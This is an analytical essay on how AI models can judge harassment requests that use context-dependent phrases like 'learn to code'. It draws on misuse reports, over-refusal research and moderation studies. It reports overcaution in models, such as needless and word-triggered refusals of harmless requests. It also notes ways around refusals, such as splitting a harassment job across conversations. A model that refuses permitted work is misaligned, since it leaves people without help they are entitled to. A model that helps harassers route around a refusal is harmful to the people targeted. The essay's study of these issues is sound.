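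Judgment handles new cases better than rules do. A model that understands why comparing people to vermin is harmful can recognize a comparison it has never seen. Askell and colleagues also worry that a badly chosen rule could teach a model the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. A model trained to refuse whenever "Day of the Rope" appears could learn a similar lesson.

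But judgment is hard for outsiders to inspect. When Twitter relied on it in 2019, people who believed the company was biased had no way to check. A model could decline jokes about one side's journalists, write them about the other's, and give a plausible explanation every time. A persistent user may also argue a model out of a sound judgment more easily than out of a fixed rule. And a model used by millions of people repeats its mistakes far more often than any single moderator could.

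Worked examples can supply some of what both approaches lack, but only if they are difficult. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on hard cases. Some of the older harassment examples have the same problem. In one, a user says he taunts a gay schoolmate and has run out of ideas, so the right response is obvious. A more useful example would be a user who asks for one teasing reply to a former colleague and gradually works up to ten. If a developer published its preferred answer at each step, with reasons, a model could apply those reasons to phrases that nobody has thought of yet, and outsiders could test whether it did.

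## Deciding a request

A model has to decide immediately whether to help, usually based on one conversation. The procedure below arranges the clues from the Oversight Board's cases and the signs of an organized campaign into steps, none of which involves looking up the phrase on a list.

### Five steps

1. Identify the request type. When a user asks a model to explain, summarize or classify a phrase, the user will read the answer. When a user asks for a message, somebody else will read it. Translation can be either, so the model should check which way the text is going. A reporter who translates a threat that arrived this morning is a reader, while someone who translates a taunt into the reporter's language is a sender.
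2. Identify the target. It may be a real person, a group, an institution, a fictional character or nobody at all. A description such as "the woman they fired from the local paper today" picks out a person as surely as a name does. The model should consider how public the target is, what has just happened to them and whether the text will reach them.
3. Look for signs of hostile purpose or coordination, such as invented senders or a wish to get around a block. Signs of an ordinary purpose count too. The model should consider the whole conversation, because ten mild requests can add up to a campaign.
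4. Estimate what the model's help would add. The comparison is between what the user could do with the answer and what the same user could easily do without it. Writing in forty convincing voices, for example, would take most people an evening. A model that can also post the messages adds more.
5. Choose the response. The options are full help, help with part of the task, a question, a warning and a refusal. The model should pick the one that costs honest users least while removing most of the harm its help would add.

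Identifying the request type before looking for hostility prevents a common mistake. When a reporter pastes in a day's abuse and asks what it means, a model that looks for hostility first will find plenty of it and may refuse, even though the reporter is asking for an explanation of abuse that other people wrote.

The request type doesn't settle every case, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims. A harasser could also ask a model to rank insults by how much each would hurt a particular reporter. This is formally a classification task, but the answer would make the harassment worse, so the fourth step should catch it.

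### Four requests involving "learn to code"

Suppose a user asks why reporters find "learn to code" hostile. The answer is for the user to read and isn't aimed at anyone, and a harasser already knows what the phrase does. The model should explain the 2019 layoffs of journalists, how many replies they received, and the threats that came with those replies. It should also mention that most people who use the phrase mean it sincerely. It needn't add a warning against harassment.

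Another user wants to encourage a cousin to learn to code. The model should write the message because it is a single friendly note to a relative. There is a problem only if the cousin is a journalist who has just lost a job, because "learn to code" could then hurt despite the user's good intentions. The model can point this out in a sentence and suggest different wording, which the user would probably appreciate.

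The model should write a satirical column on media layoffs, with the phrase in the headline if the user wants it there. The column may well be unkind, but it addresses the public, its subject is an industry, and satirists don't have to be fair. If the user wants to ridicule one junior reporter who was laid off that day, the column starts to resemble a message to that person, and the model could suggest mocking the executives who made the cuts or an invented reporter instead. The model should also tell the user that there is little evidence journalists ever gave this advice to miners, in case the column presents it as fact. The writer can still joke about people believing it.

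The last user asks for forty replies in different voices to one reporter laid off that day, so the replies would reach a real person at a bad moment. Expressing an opinion takes only one voice, and the other thirty-nine serve to make one sender look like a crowd. The model would also be doing the most tedious part of the work. It should decline to write any of the replies, including a first batch of five. It can offer to help with a signed letter criticizing something the reporter published, or with the satirical column. The decision would be the same with a different phrase, because none of the reasoning depends on this one.

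### The arithmetic of refusing

A simple calculation shows why the explanation and the forty replies deserve different treatment even if a few people misuse both. Suppose many people send a model the same request, and let

- p be the share of senders who mean harm;
- h be the harm if one of them succeeds;
- m be the part of that harm that the model's help adds, from 0 (the sender would have done equally well alone) to 1 (the sender could have done nothing alone);
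- b be the benefit that an honest sender loses if the model refuses.

If the model helps everyone, the average benefit per request is (1 − p) × b and the average added harm is p × m × h. If it refuses everyone, both are zero. Refusal is therefore better when p × m × h is larger than (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to

p > b / (b + m × h).

If b = 1 and h = 10, a successful act of harassment does ten times as much harm as an honest answer does good. An explanation adds very little to what a harasser can do, say m = 0.05, so the threshold is 1 / 1.5, or 67%, and the model should explain the phrase unless more than two thirds of the people asking mean harm. Forty replies add much more, say m = 0.8, which lowers the threshold to 1 / 9, or 11%.

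These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table shows how the threshold changes with h when b is fixed at 1. It also includes a request for a single reply, with m = 0.1.

| Request | h = 2 | h = 10 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the phrase (m = 0.05) | 91% | 67% | 29% |
| Write one reply (m = 0.1) | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Write forty replies (m = 0.8) | 38% | 11% | 2% |

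Only the ratio of h to b matters, so raising the benefit has the same effect as lowering the harm. A reporter who needs to know whether a coded message is a threat gets far more from an explanation than a curious reader does. If b rises from 1 to 5 while h stays at 10, the threshold for explaining falls from 91% to 67%.

The procedure's steps supply the inputs. The target mostly determines h, which is larger for a person who is in danger or has just had a terrible day. Signs of hostile purpose change p, and the request type and the fourth step determine m.

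The value of m is open to dispute because a determined harasser can always try another model. If every developer set m at zero for that reason, every model would write the forty replies, and each developer would justify this by pointing to the others. A more sensible baseline is what a typical harasser would do if the model declined. Many people who act in anger would not install a different model and start again, although a professional operation would.

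The formula also treats a benefit to the user and a harm to the target as interchangeable, although the target never agreed to the exchange. A developer who objects to this can give h more weight. The formula doesn't count any objection to being the author of a cruel message, either. A developer may not want its model to write a death threat to a real person, even if the sender could easily have written one.

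### When nobody knows p or h

A model can rarely estimate accurately how many senders mean harm or how much harm they would do, and a developer could choose numbers that justify what it already wanted to do. Even so, the formula doesn't always need precise inputs, because it can show how extreme they would have to be to change the answer.

Suppose 1% of people who ask for an explanation of "learn to code" mean harm. With m = 0.05, refusing would be right only if a successful act of harassment did about 2,000 times as much harm as an explanation does good. Now suppose 90% of people who ask for the forty replies mean harm. Helping would be right only if the harm were less than about a seventh of the benefit to an honest user. Neither condition seems likely, so a developer can confidently explain the phrase and refuse to write the replies without knowing p or h exactly.

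Details in a request can also change p a great deal. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask for jokes about a journalist mean to harass that journalist, and harassers are 50 times as likely as other people to ask for several invented voices. About one in three people who ask for invented voices would then be a harasser. That is well above the 11% threshold for forty replies but well below the 67% threshold for an explanation. But a model shouldn't count related details twice. People who want many messages usually want them in different voices, so the second detail adds little once the model has accounted for the first.

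The objection is strongest for the single reply. Its threshold is 50% when h = 10, but the true share of hostile senders might be 5% on a quiet day and 60% on the evening of a mass layoff. The formula can't settle such a case, and a response between full help and refusal is often better than guessing.

### What the evidence shows about harassment requests

Studies of how people use chatbots don't provide a value for p. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) observes that hundreds of millions of people use AI models but that little is known about how. It draws on WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations that it calls probably the best public dataset available. WildChat isn't representative, though. Its users chatted through a site for machine learning developers and first had to agree that their conversations might become public, which would give someone planning to harass a reporter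 a good reason to go elsewhere.

Safety researchers collect risky requests on purpose, so their samples don't represent all requests. When OpenAI tested a new way of training models to handle unsafe requests, it used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, some of them about hate speech. Researchers can use a sample like that to measure how a model responds to hateful requests, but not to estimate what share of the people who ask for a joke about a reporter are harassers, because it leaves out most of the ordinary requests for jokes.

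Developers' misuse reports show more clearly what harassing requests look like. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network, probably from China, that targeted the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. Accounts linked to the network posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film. The network then used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Urdu that made the video look popular. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, and the TikTok video showed 199, so ChatGPT had probably written most of the comments on it.

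The same report covers a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write thousands of political comments, typically of up to ten words each. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned two more clusters of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI has also described operators who generated large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of them to harass dissidents. The operators often specified the number of comments, a character limit and a colloquial tone. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, lists mass commenting among the activities of an Iranian operation. So the request for forty replies in different voices closely resembles real requests.

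OpenAI's report of February 2026 describes the most detailed case, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a large effort to silence critics of the government. In one campaign, according to the user, operators used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about a single pro-Taiwan account, and sent its owner images of terrorism. In another, they insulted a dissident until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports against his replies. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI confirmed parts of the activity from public posts but couldn't verify all of it. If the claims are accurate, h can be very large even when most of the messages are petty.

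This case also bears on m. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal didn't stop an organization that claimed to have hundreds of staff and its own locally installed models, but that is weak evidence about whether a refusal would stop an individual with a grudge, who has neither. The later request also shows why a model should read the material even in a routine editing job, because this status report described a harassment campaign.

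OpenAI found that the campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. It concluded more generally that the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more than the use of AI. The company behind the Philippine comments posted several hundred under one news story, which had about 23,000 comments in total, and none of the comments OpenAI found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

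Bulk comments can still do significant harm, because a harasser, unlike a propagandist, needs only the target to see them. A few hundred comments are easy to overlook in a thread of 23,000, but one reporter would find it hard to miss that many in their notifications. A developer that measured harm by likes and shares would set h far too low.

These reports are still a poor guide to how common harassment is. OpenAI publishes cases that its investigators found and chose to describe, and most of them involve governments, companies or criminal networks. A teenager who asks for taunts about a classmate, or a man who wants messages to a former partner, is much less likely to appear in a report on influence operations. Developers could help by publishing how many requests for messages to named individuals they receive, what share they judge to be harassment, and how they decide.

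### From refusing to helping safely

Until recently, developers trained most models to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. It illustrates the old method's weakness with two requests to an earlier model, o3, for the same electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound. The model answered the request that read like a technical exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

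The new method trains a model to choose among three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. If a full answer would be risky, it gives general guidance within the limits of the safety policy. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative. During training, OpenAI scores each response for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores, so a dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores low even though it is safe.

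OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Reviewers used to ask whether a user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, but now they ask whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Meaningful facilitation is close to m in the formula. But if a user clearly states a harmful purpose, the model should decline even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

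Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training, and by comparing GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful. That comparison can't isolate the method's effect, because the two models differed in many other ways. Between the two smaller models, the new method improved safety on requests with unclear intent and kept it about the same on malicious ones overall, with a larger gain on malicious requests in the hate category. Safe responses to malicious requests also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered alternatives where the older version had just refused.

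These results only partly apply to context-dependent phrases. The tests covered illicit behavior, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but had no separate category for harassment of individuals. Most of the requests with unclear intent concerned illicit behavior, where the danger usually lies in the details, so a model can describe how car thieves generally work and leave out the instructions. A taunt has no such details to leave out, and a vaguer one may hurt just as much, so for harassment the model has to leave out the real target or the large number of messages instead.

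### Choosing a response short of refusal

A question is useful when the answer will change what the model writes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discouraged questions that served only to decide whether to refuse, so asking where the text will appear is better than asking why the user wants it. If the user says it is for a short story, the model can write a usable scene with a narrator and an invented reporter. The model doesn't have to know whether the user told the truth, because the scene would be mostly useless to a harasser.

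A model that questions everyone who mentions a notorious phrase treats them all as suspects. It should ask questions only in cases like the single reply to a layoff announcement, and it doesn't need to ask about the cousin's message.

Leaving out the named target works well for writing that has a purpose beyond reaching that person. A column about layoffs loses little if it mocks a fictional newsroom. But omitting the name doesn't work for the forty replies. If the model addresses these short messages to "a reporter", the user can still send them all to the real reporter unchanged. To make the text hard to misuse, the model has to tie it to an invented setting or change its form.

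Partial help can improve the outcome for honest users and targets alike. Suppose a user asks for the forty replies and says they are for a novel. Instead of a list of messages, the model could write a scene in which an invented reporter reads through them, with most of the messages described and not quoted. Say this gives a real novelist 60% of the benefit of the full list and reduces m from 0.8 to 0.05. With b = 1 and h = 10, the best response depends on p as follows:

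- below about 5%, write the forty replies;
- between about 5% and 55%, write the scene;
- above about 55%, refuse.

A model that could only comply or refuse would have switched to refusing when 11% of senders meant harm. It would have given everyone the full list at 8% and refused everyone at 30%. The numbers are again illustrative, but the pattern is general. Partial help is most valuable when it keeps most of the benefit to honest senders and little of the harm, and developers should look in advance for partial answers to common requests that do this.

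Partial help is a mistake if it is still harmful. If a model writes ten of the forty replies to the laid-off reporter, the user can come back for the rest. It is also a mistake to decline to write the messages but supply a list of themes, a posting schedule and advice on making the accounts look different.

### How to word a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how models phrase refusals. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models from six companies, the newest released in early 2026, and used another model to label the 3,200 responses. About 77% of the responses were refusals. The models justified 70% of these refusals on ethical grounds, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to do the task in 1%. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%.

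OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 4% or lower. This change matters less than the moral criticism, which Li and colleagues worried could leave users feeling shamed or provoked. Their concern is reasonable, but they didn't test how users reacted.

The concern is stronger for context-dependent phrases than for the requests in the study, which had all been labeled unsafe. Someone who asks for help building a bomb has little cause to complain about a moral objection, but someone who asks for a joke with a notorious emoji may not know its reputation. A model that calls the second request hateful risks accusing an innocent person on weak evidence.

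A refusal should therefore describe the request without commenting on the user's character, so that an honest user learns what to change. For the forty replies, the model could say that it won't write messages from invented people to someone who has just lost a job, and then offer the signed letter. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to keep the refusal but add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

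Explaining the reason for a refusal could also teach a harasser how to rephrase, but this matters less when the refusal is based on the target and the number of messages. A user who removes the real reporter, the invented senders and the large quantity from the request also removes most of the harm. The main remaining workaround is to split the job across several conversations, which the developer can detect only by looking at activity across the whole account.

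### What happens when a platform warns the sender

A model can also help while warning the user that the message may hurt someone. Social media companies have tested such warnings on a large scale, though on people who had already written a post themselves.

Meta adopted its warnings partly because of the "cowardly bot" case. The Oversight Board had recommended that when Meta removes a post over a single insulting word or phrase, it should tell the user promptly so that they can repost the rest. Meta went further and began to warn users before enforcing its rules, when its systems detected a probable violation with high confidence. Users could then read the policy, delete the post and post again without the offending part.

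Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* (2025) reports that over 12 weeks in 2023, the company showed warnings on more than 100 million pieces of content, including over 17 million for bullying and harassment. Users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time overall and more than 25% of the time for bullying and harassment, which implies that they deleted at least 4 million posts Meta suspected of bullying or harassment.

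Meta reported no control group, so the figures don't show how many of these posts the warnings prevented. Some users would have deleted their posts anyway, and others may have posted the same insult again in different words. The users who ignored a warning may also have written the worst posts.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports an experiment in which Twitter randomly divided about 219,000 users into two groups for six weeks in early 2021. When people in one group were about to send a reply that an algorithm had classified as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. The other group saw no prompt. Prompted users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and canceled 9%.

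The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall, an average of 5.8 per person instead of 6.2. Users changed or canceled 31% of the replies that triggered a prompt, but the total fell by much less. Some of the revised replies were probably still offensive, and Twitter never prompted anyone more than twice a day. Meta's deletion rate may similarly overstate the benefit of its warnings.

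Katsaros and colleagues also found that the prompts did not reduce the total number of replies people sent, which suggests that they discouraged offensive messages without driving people out of conversations. But users were more likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw a prompt than on later occasions. If a model attaches a warning to every answer about a sensitive phrase, users will probably stop reading it.

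Twitter's prompt would also have missed most of the problem in the "learn to code" case, because the algorithm checked for offensive text and the phrase isn't offensive. A model is better able to recognize the harm if the user has mentioned the recipient's layoff.

Other interventions have done less to change behavior. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, in which hiding offensive content did not change how users behaved. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. In an experiment with 893 people, they found no significant change in toxic behavior over the following month compared with a control group. A model that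 lectures a user about harassment is therefore unlikely to reform them. The Twitter prompt required much less of people and appeared just before they sent the message.

As a rough guide, if a warning reduced the harm from the forty replies by 6.4%, the figure from the Twitter result, the formula's threshold for refusing would rise from 11.1% to about 11.8%. Even a 25% reduction, which takes Meta's deletion rate at face value, would raise it only to about 14%. A warning can't justify writing the replies, and the person who asked for forty voices already knows that they will upset the reporter.

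Warnings help most when the user doesn't know what a phrase means to its recipient. Someone who means well in telling a journalist cousin to "learn to code" would want to know that some journalists hear the phrase as a taunt. A teacher about to put an unfamiliar emoji on a class poster would want to know what else it can mean. These users need one sentence of information along with the help they asked for.

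## Testing for needless refusals and missed harassment

A model can avoid needless refusals by refusing nothing, or avoid missing harassment that uses "learn to code" by refusing every request that contains the phrase. A developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error, and on the same phrases. If the harassing prompts in a test are full of slurs and the harmless ones are about gardening, a crude word filter will get nearly all of them right. In use, the same filter will block a reporter who pastes in a slur to ask what it means and allow a harasser's request for forty pieces of polite career advice.

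*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so how often a model refused harmless prompts did not help predict how often it would produce harmful text. These are some of the paper's results on OR-Bench, which includes both toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look risky.

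| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

These models are small and now old, but the pattern is still useful. Making a particular model more cautious usually reduces missed harassment but increases needless refusals. This tradeoff does not hold across different models. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures because it was better at distinguishing harmless prompts from toxic ones, while Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and was still unsafe.

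### Refusals triggered by a single word

Models sometimes refuse needlessly because they react to a word rather than to the request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this in eight open models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. They took 130 prompts that all eight models had answered and added to each one a harm-associated word unrelated to the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In one model they examined closely, this happened even when the model could reliably pick out the stray word in a separate conversation.

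Those prompts were harmful, so some of the new refusals were correct by accident. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal directly by taking harmless prompts that a model had refused and replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the effect. The requests were equally harmless before and after the change, so the original refusals had depended on vocabulary.

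The researchers also ranked about 70,000 words by how strongly each pushed one of the models toward refusing. Slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crimes were near the top. When they added ten of the strongest words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. The rankings differed considerably between models, so a developer can't assume that another model's list of trigger words applies to their own. The study didn't cover the largest commercial models, which may be less sensitive.

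For context-dependent phrases, this sensitivity should cause both needless refusals and missed harassment. A reporter who pastes in a day's abuse to ask what the messages mean will include slurs, which are among the strongest triggers. The forty replies telling a laid-off reporter to learn to code contain no trigger words. Making the model more sensitive to words would therefore hurt the reporter without stopping the harasser. This is an inference from Zhang and colleagues' results, since they did not test harassment, but a developer can check it by giving a model both requests.

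Other research suggests that the reporter's problem is realistic. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that when a model looks up documents before answering, harmful text in those documents could make it refuse a harmless question. Naming a group can also lead to refusals, so a policy meant to protect a group can stop its members from talking about themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish, and that the later Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

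The text of a policy can also cause refusals. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers put long safety rules in a model's instructions, the model tended to match harmless requests to prohibited categories that didn't apply. But adding one sentence to a very short safety instruction raised the rate of safe responses by more than 10% on average. A developer whose long harassment policy includes notorious phrases as examples should run the same tests with and without the examples.

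### From risky words to changed contexts

The early tests focused on vocabulary. HateCheck, published in 2021, tested hate speech classifiers with short sentences sorted by type, including harmless ones in which people quote hate to condemn it. XSTest (2024) applied a similar idea to chatbots by pairing safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench then automatically generated about 80,000 prompts.

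These tests are good at finding models that react to words like "kill". They are less useful for context-dependent phrases because you can tell from the wording of each test prompt whether it is safe. A request to kill a Python process is clearly harmless, but a request for a wry "learn to code" reply doesn't reveal whether the recipient is a friend.

More recent tests keep the request the same and change its context. *CASE-Bench*, which Sun, Zhan and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, argues that judging requests in isolation encourages refusals when an answer would be safe. The researchers wrote a safe context and an unsafe one for each of 450 requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of unsafe instructions. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations. In the results published by AIMS Lab, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments matched those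 of the majority of workers 89% of the time, the highest rate among seven models, and Llama 3 70B's matched 86% of the time.

So even models from 2024 could use context fairly well when asked to. But the test measured judgments about safety, and a model that judges a request correctly may still refuse it when a user makes it. The benchmark is also of little use for testing phrases that look innocent, because all its requests began as unsafe instructions.

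*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines synthetic speech that seems harmful by itself with background noise that explains it, such as the sounds of a game, a kitchen or an emergency. The researchers started with 50 background scenes and ten spoken lines for each, then produced 3,000 clips by changing the speaker's gender, emotion and speed. Human listeners checked a tenth of the clips and judged 92% of the spoken lines harmful by themselves and 95% of the full clips harmless.

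The 12 audio models that Yang and colleagues tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless clips. The researchers also played the models the speech without its background, which a safe model should refuse, and combined both results into one score. Measuring only one kind of error can miss large differences between models. Qwen2-Audio and GPT-Audio-Mini refused similar shares of the harmless clips, 18% and 20%, but calculations from the combined scores show that Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% of the harmful speech and GPT-Audio-Mini only about 26%.

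Two models can get the same combined score while making very different errors. A developer should report the rates of needless refusals and missed harassment separately and let readers decide how to weigh them.

Context can also change during a conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues) contains paired safe and unsafe dialogues about realistic images. In some, the user's harmful purpose emerges gradually, and in others the same scene serves either a harmless goal or an exploitative one. The same design could test how a model handles the user who asks for one teasing reply to a former colleague and works up to ten. A tester could write a second conversation that begins with the same three requests but turns out to be about a retirement party. A model reacts too early if it refuses at the third message in both conversations, and too late if it is still writing replies after learning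 that the colleague has stopped answering.

### How well models recognize coded language

Models miss some harassment because they fail to interpret a phrase correctly. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell which of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts contained coded language. Two trained annotators found coded language in about 45% of the posts, so a model that always answered no would have been right about 55% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 82% and DeepSeek V4 80%. Developers have since released stronger models.

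The type of code made a large difference. GPT-5.4 caught 83% of the posts that used emojis or other symbols as code, but only 56% of those that gave an ordinary expression a new meaning, the type closest to "learn to code". When the researchers added a description of 11 ways to encode a meaning to the prompt, the figures rose to 93% and 71%. The longer prompt also produced more false alarms, and the share of expressions marked as coded that really were coded fell from 79% to 71%.

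The models were much weaker in Chinese. Without the extra description, GPT-5.4 was right on 58% of 800 online reviews and DeepSeek V4 on 55%, which is little better than guessing because about half the reviews were coded. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 72%. A developer that tests only in English could miss a serious weakness.

Firoozfar and colleagues stress that coded language isn't necessarily harmful. Vulnerable people, for example, use codes to protect themselves. A model that recognizes a code should look more closely at the request rather than refuse it.

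Examples of a phrase in use help models understand it much better. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from 2024 on the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, one white supremacist and one for incels, an online community hostile to women. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 45% of the incel terms without context and 90% when given ten posts that used the term. It also made mistakes, such as translating an expression for the mass murder of women as "extreme emotional distress". A parent or teacher who relied on that translation would badly underestimate the danger.

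Users rarely supply ten examples, but a model that can search the web may be able to find them. Developers should therefore test a model with the tools its users will have. They should also include some phrases that are too new to appear in the training data, because a model may have memorized the famous ones.

Hostility can also be hard to recognize when the words are polite and include no coded terms. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) contrasts two remarks in Chinese. In one, somebody swears harmlessly while praising a friend's skill at a video game. In the other, somebody makes a sexist insinuation without using a rude word, saying that a woman was promoted so quickly that she must be good at communicating with male bosses.

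Knowing the target makes such remarks easier to classify. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which adding information about the target substantially improved models' detection of hate. It also cites research in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. Both findings concern older models, but they support including the target in the test prompt. A developer can test the same remark with and without its target to see how much the model's judgment improves.

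Less is known about emojis. In *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025), GPT-4o identified emojis that added to the offense in 7,142 of 9,285 offensive tweets (77%). Because all of the tweets were already offensive, the result doesn't show whether the model could distinguish a monkey emoji used as a racist insult from one posted under a video of a zoo. A test for that would need the same emoji in both offensive and harmless posts.

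*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found, in experiments with seven models, that more heavily disguised text was harder to detect but also harder to understand. Harassers can therefore disguise a message only so far if they want the target to understand it. This limit doesn't apply to phrases like "learn to code", which they use undisguised.

### Language models as moderators

Developers increasingly use one language model to check what another model or a person has written. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well this works on ordinary posts. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a very large number of others.

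Older classifiers had the same problem, and Tonneau and colleagues examined their false alarms. The largest category was tweets that were crude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. A reporter's request to explain an abusive message would fall into this last category.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest, so human moderators could find much of the hate by reading a small part of the total. The researchers recommend using AI to rank tweets for review and leaving the decisions to people. An AI developer can do the same when it reviews accounts for misuse. But a model in a conversation has to answer immediately, so human reviewers can't correct its refusals before the user sees them.

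GPT-5-mini looks better in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which compared its labels with human ones on about 7,800 texts that other models had written about various groups. The model agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. It was also less accurate on texts about Black and Asian people than on those about Christians, so an overall score can hide poor performance on a group that often suffers abuse.

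Meta uses language models in a more limited way, mainly to recheck posts already flagged for removal, as discussed in the monkey emoji cases. It also told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it has stopped removing most hateful posts based on automated detection alone and usually waits for a report from a user or a Trusted Partner. Both practices are meant to prevent wrongful removals.

A second opinion on removals can reduce over-enforcement but not under-enforcement, because the second model never reviews the posts that the first one left up. Meta could catch some of the missed violations by also getting a second opinion on posts that it has left up despite many reports. An AI developer that reviews only its model's refusals will likewise miss harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so it should also review a sample of fulfilled requests.

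### When harassment is rare

A filter with low error rates can still stop more harmless requests than harassing ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests containing a phrase are attempts at harassment. A filter that catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly stops 5% of the other requests would block 45 harassing requests and about 500 harmless ones.

| | Harassing | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 45 | about 498 |
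| Allowed | 5 | about 9,452 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 |

The filter refuses about 498 honest requests and 45 harassing ones. Only one in twelve of the people it refuses (about 8%) was trying to harass anyone, which is below even the illustrative 11% threshold for refusing the forty replies.

A typical benchmark would hide this problem. On a test with 500 harassing and 500 honest prompts, the same filter would stop 450 harassing prompts and 25 honest ones, so about 95% of its refusals would be correct. Its error rates are the same in real use, but a smaller share of its refusals is correct because harassment is much rarer there. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the filter is right on about 95% of the 10,000 requests, while a filter that stopped nothing would be right on 99.5%.

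The same arithmetic helps reconcile the two studies of language models as moderators. Nearly half of the texts given to GPT-5-mini were hateful. It caught 92% of those and wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected, only about 1.5% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

One remedy is a more accurate filter, but for half of the refusals in the example to be correct, it would have to stop fewer than 0.5% of honest requests instead of 5%.

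The developer can also apply the filter to fewer requests. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 requests ask for several messages to a real person, and these include 40 of the 50 harassing requests. If the developer runs the filter only on those 200, with the same error rates, it will stop 36 harassing requests and 8 honest ones. That is nine fewer harassing requests stopped than before, and about 490 fewer honest ones. The ten harassing requests it doesn't examine are mostly for single messages, which the sender could easily have written alone.

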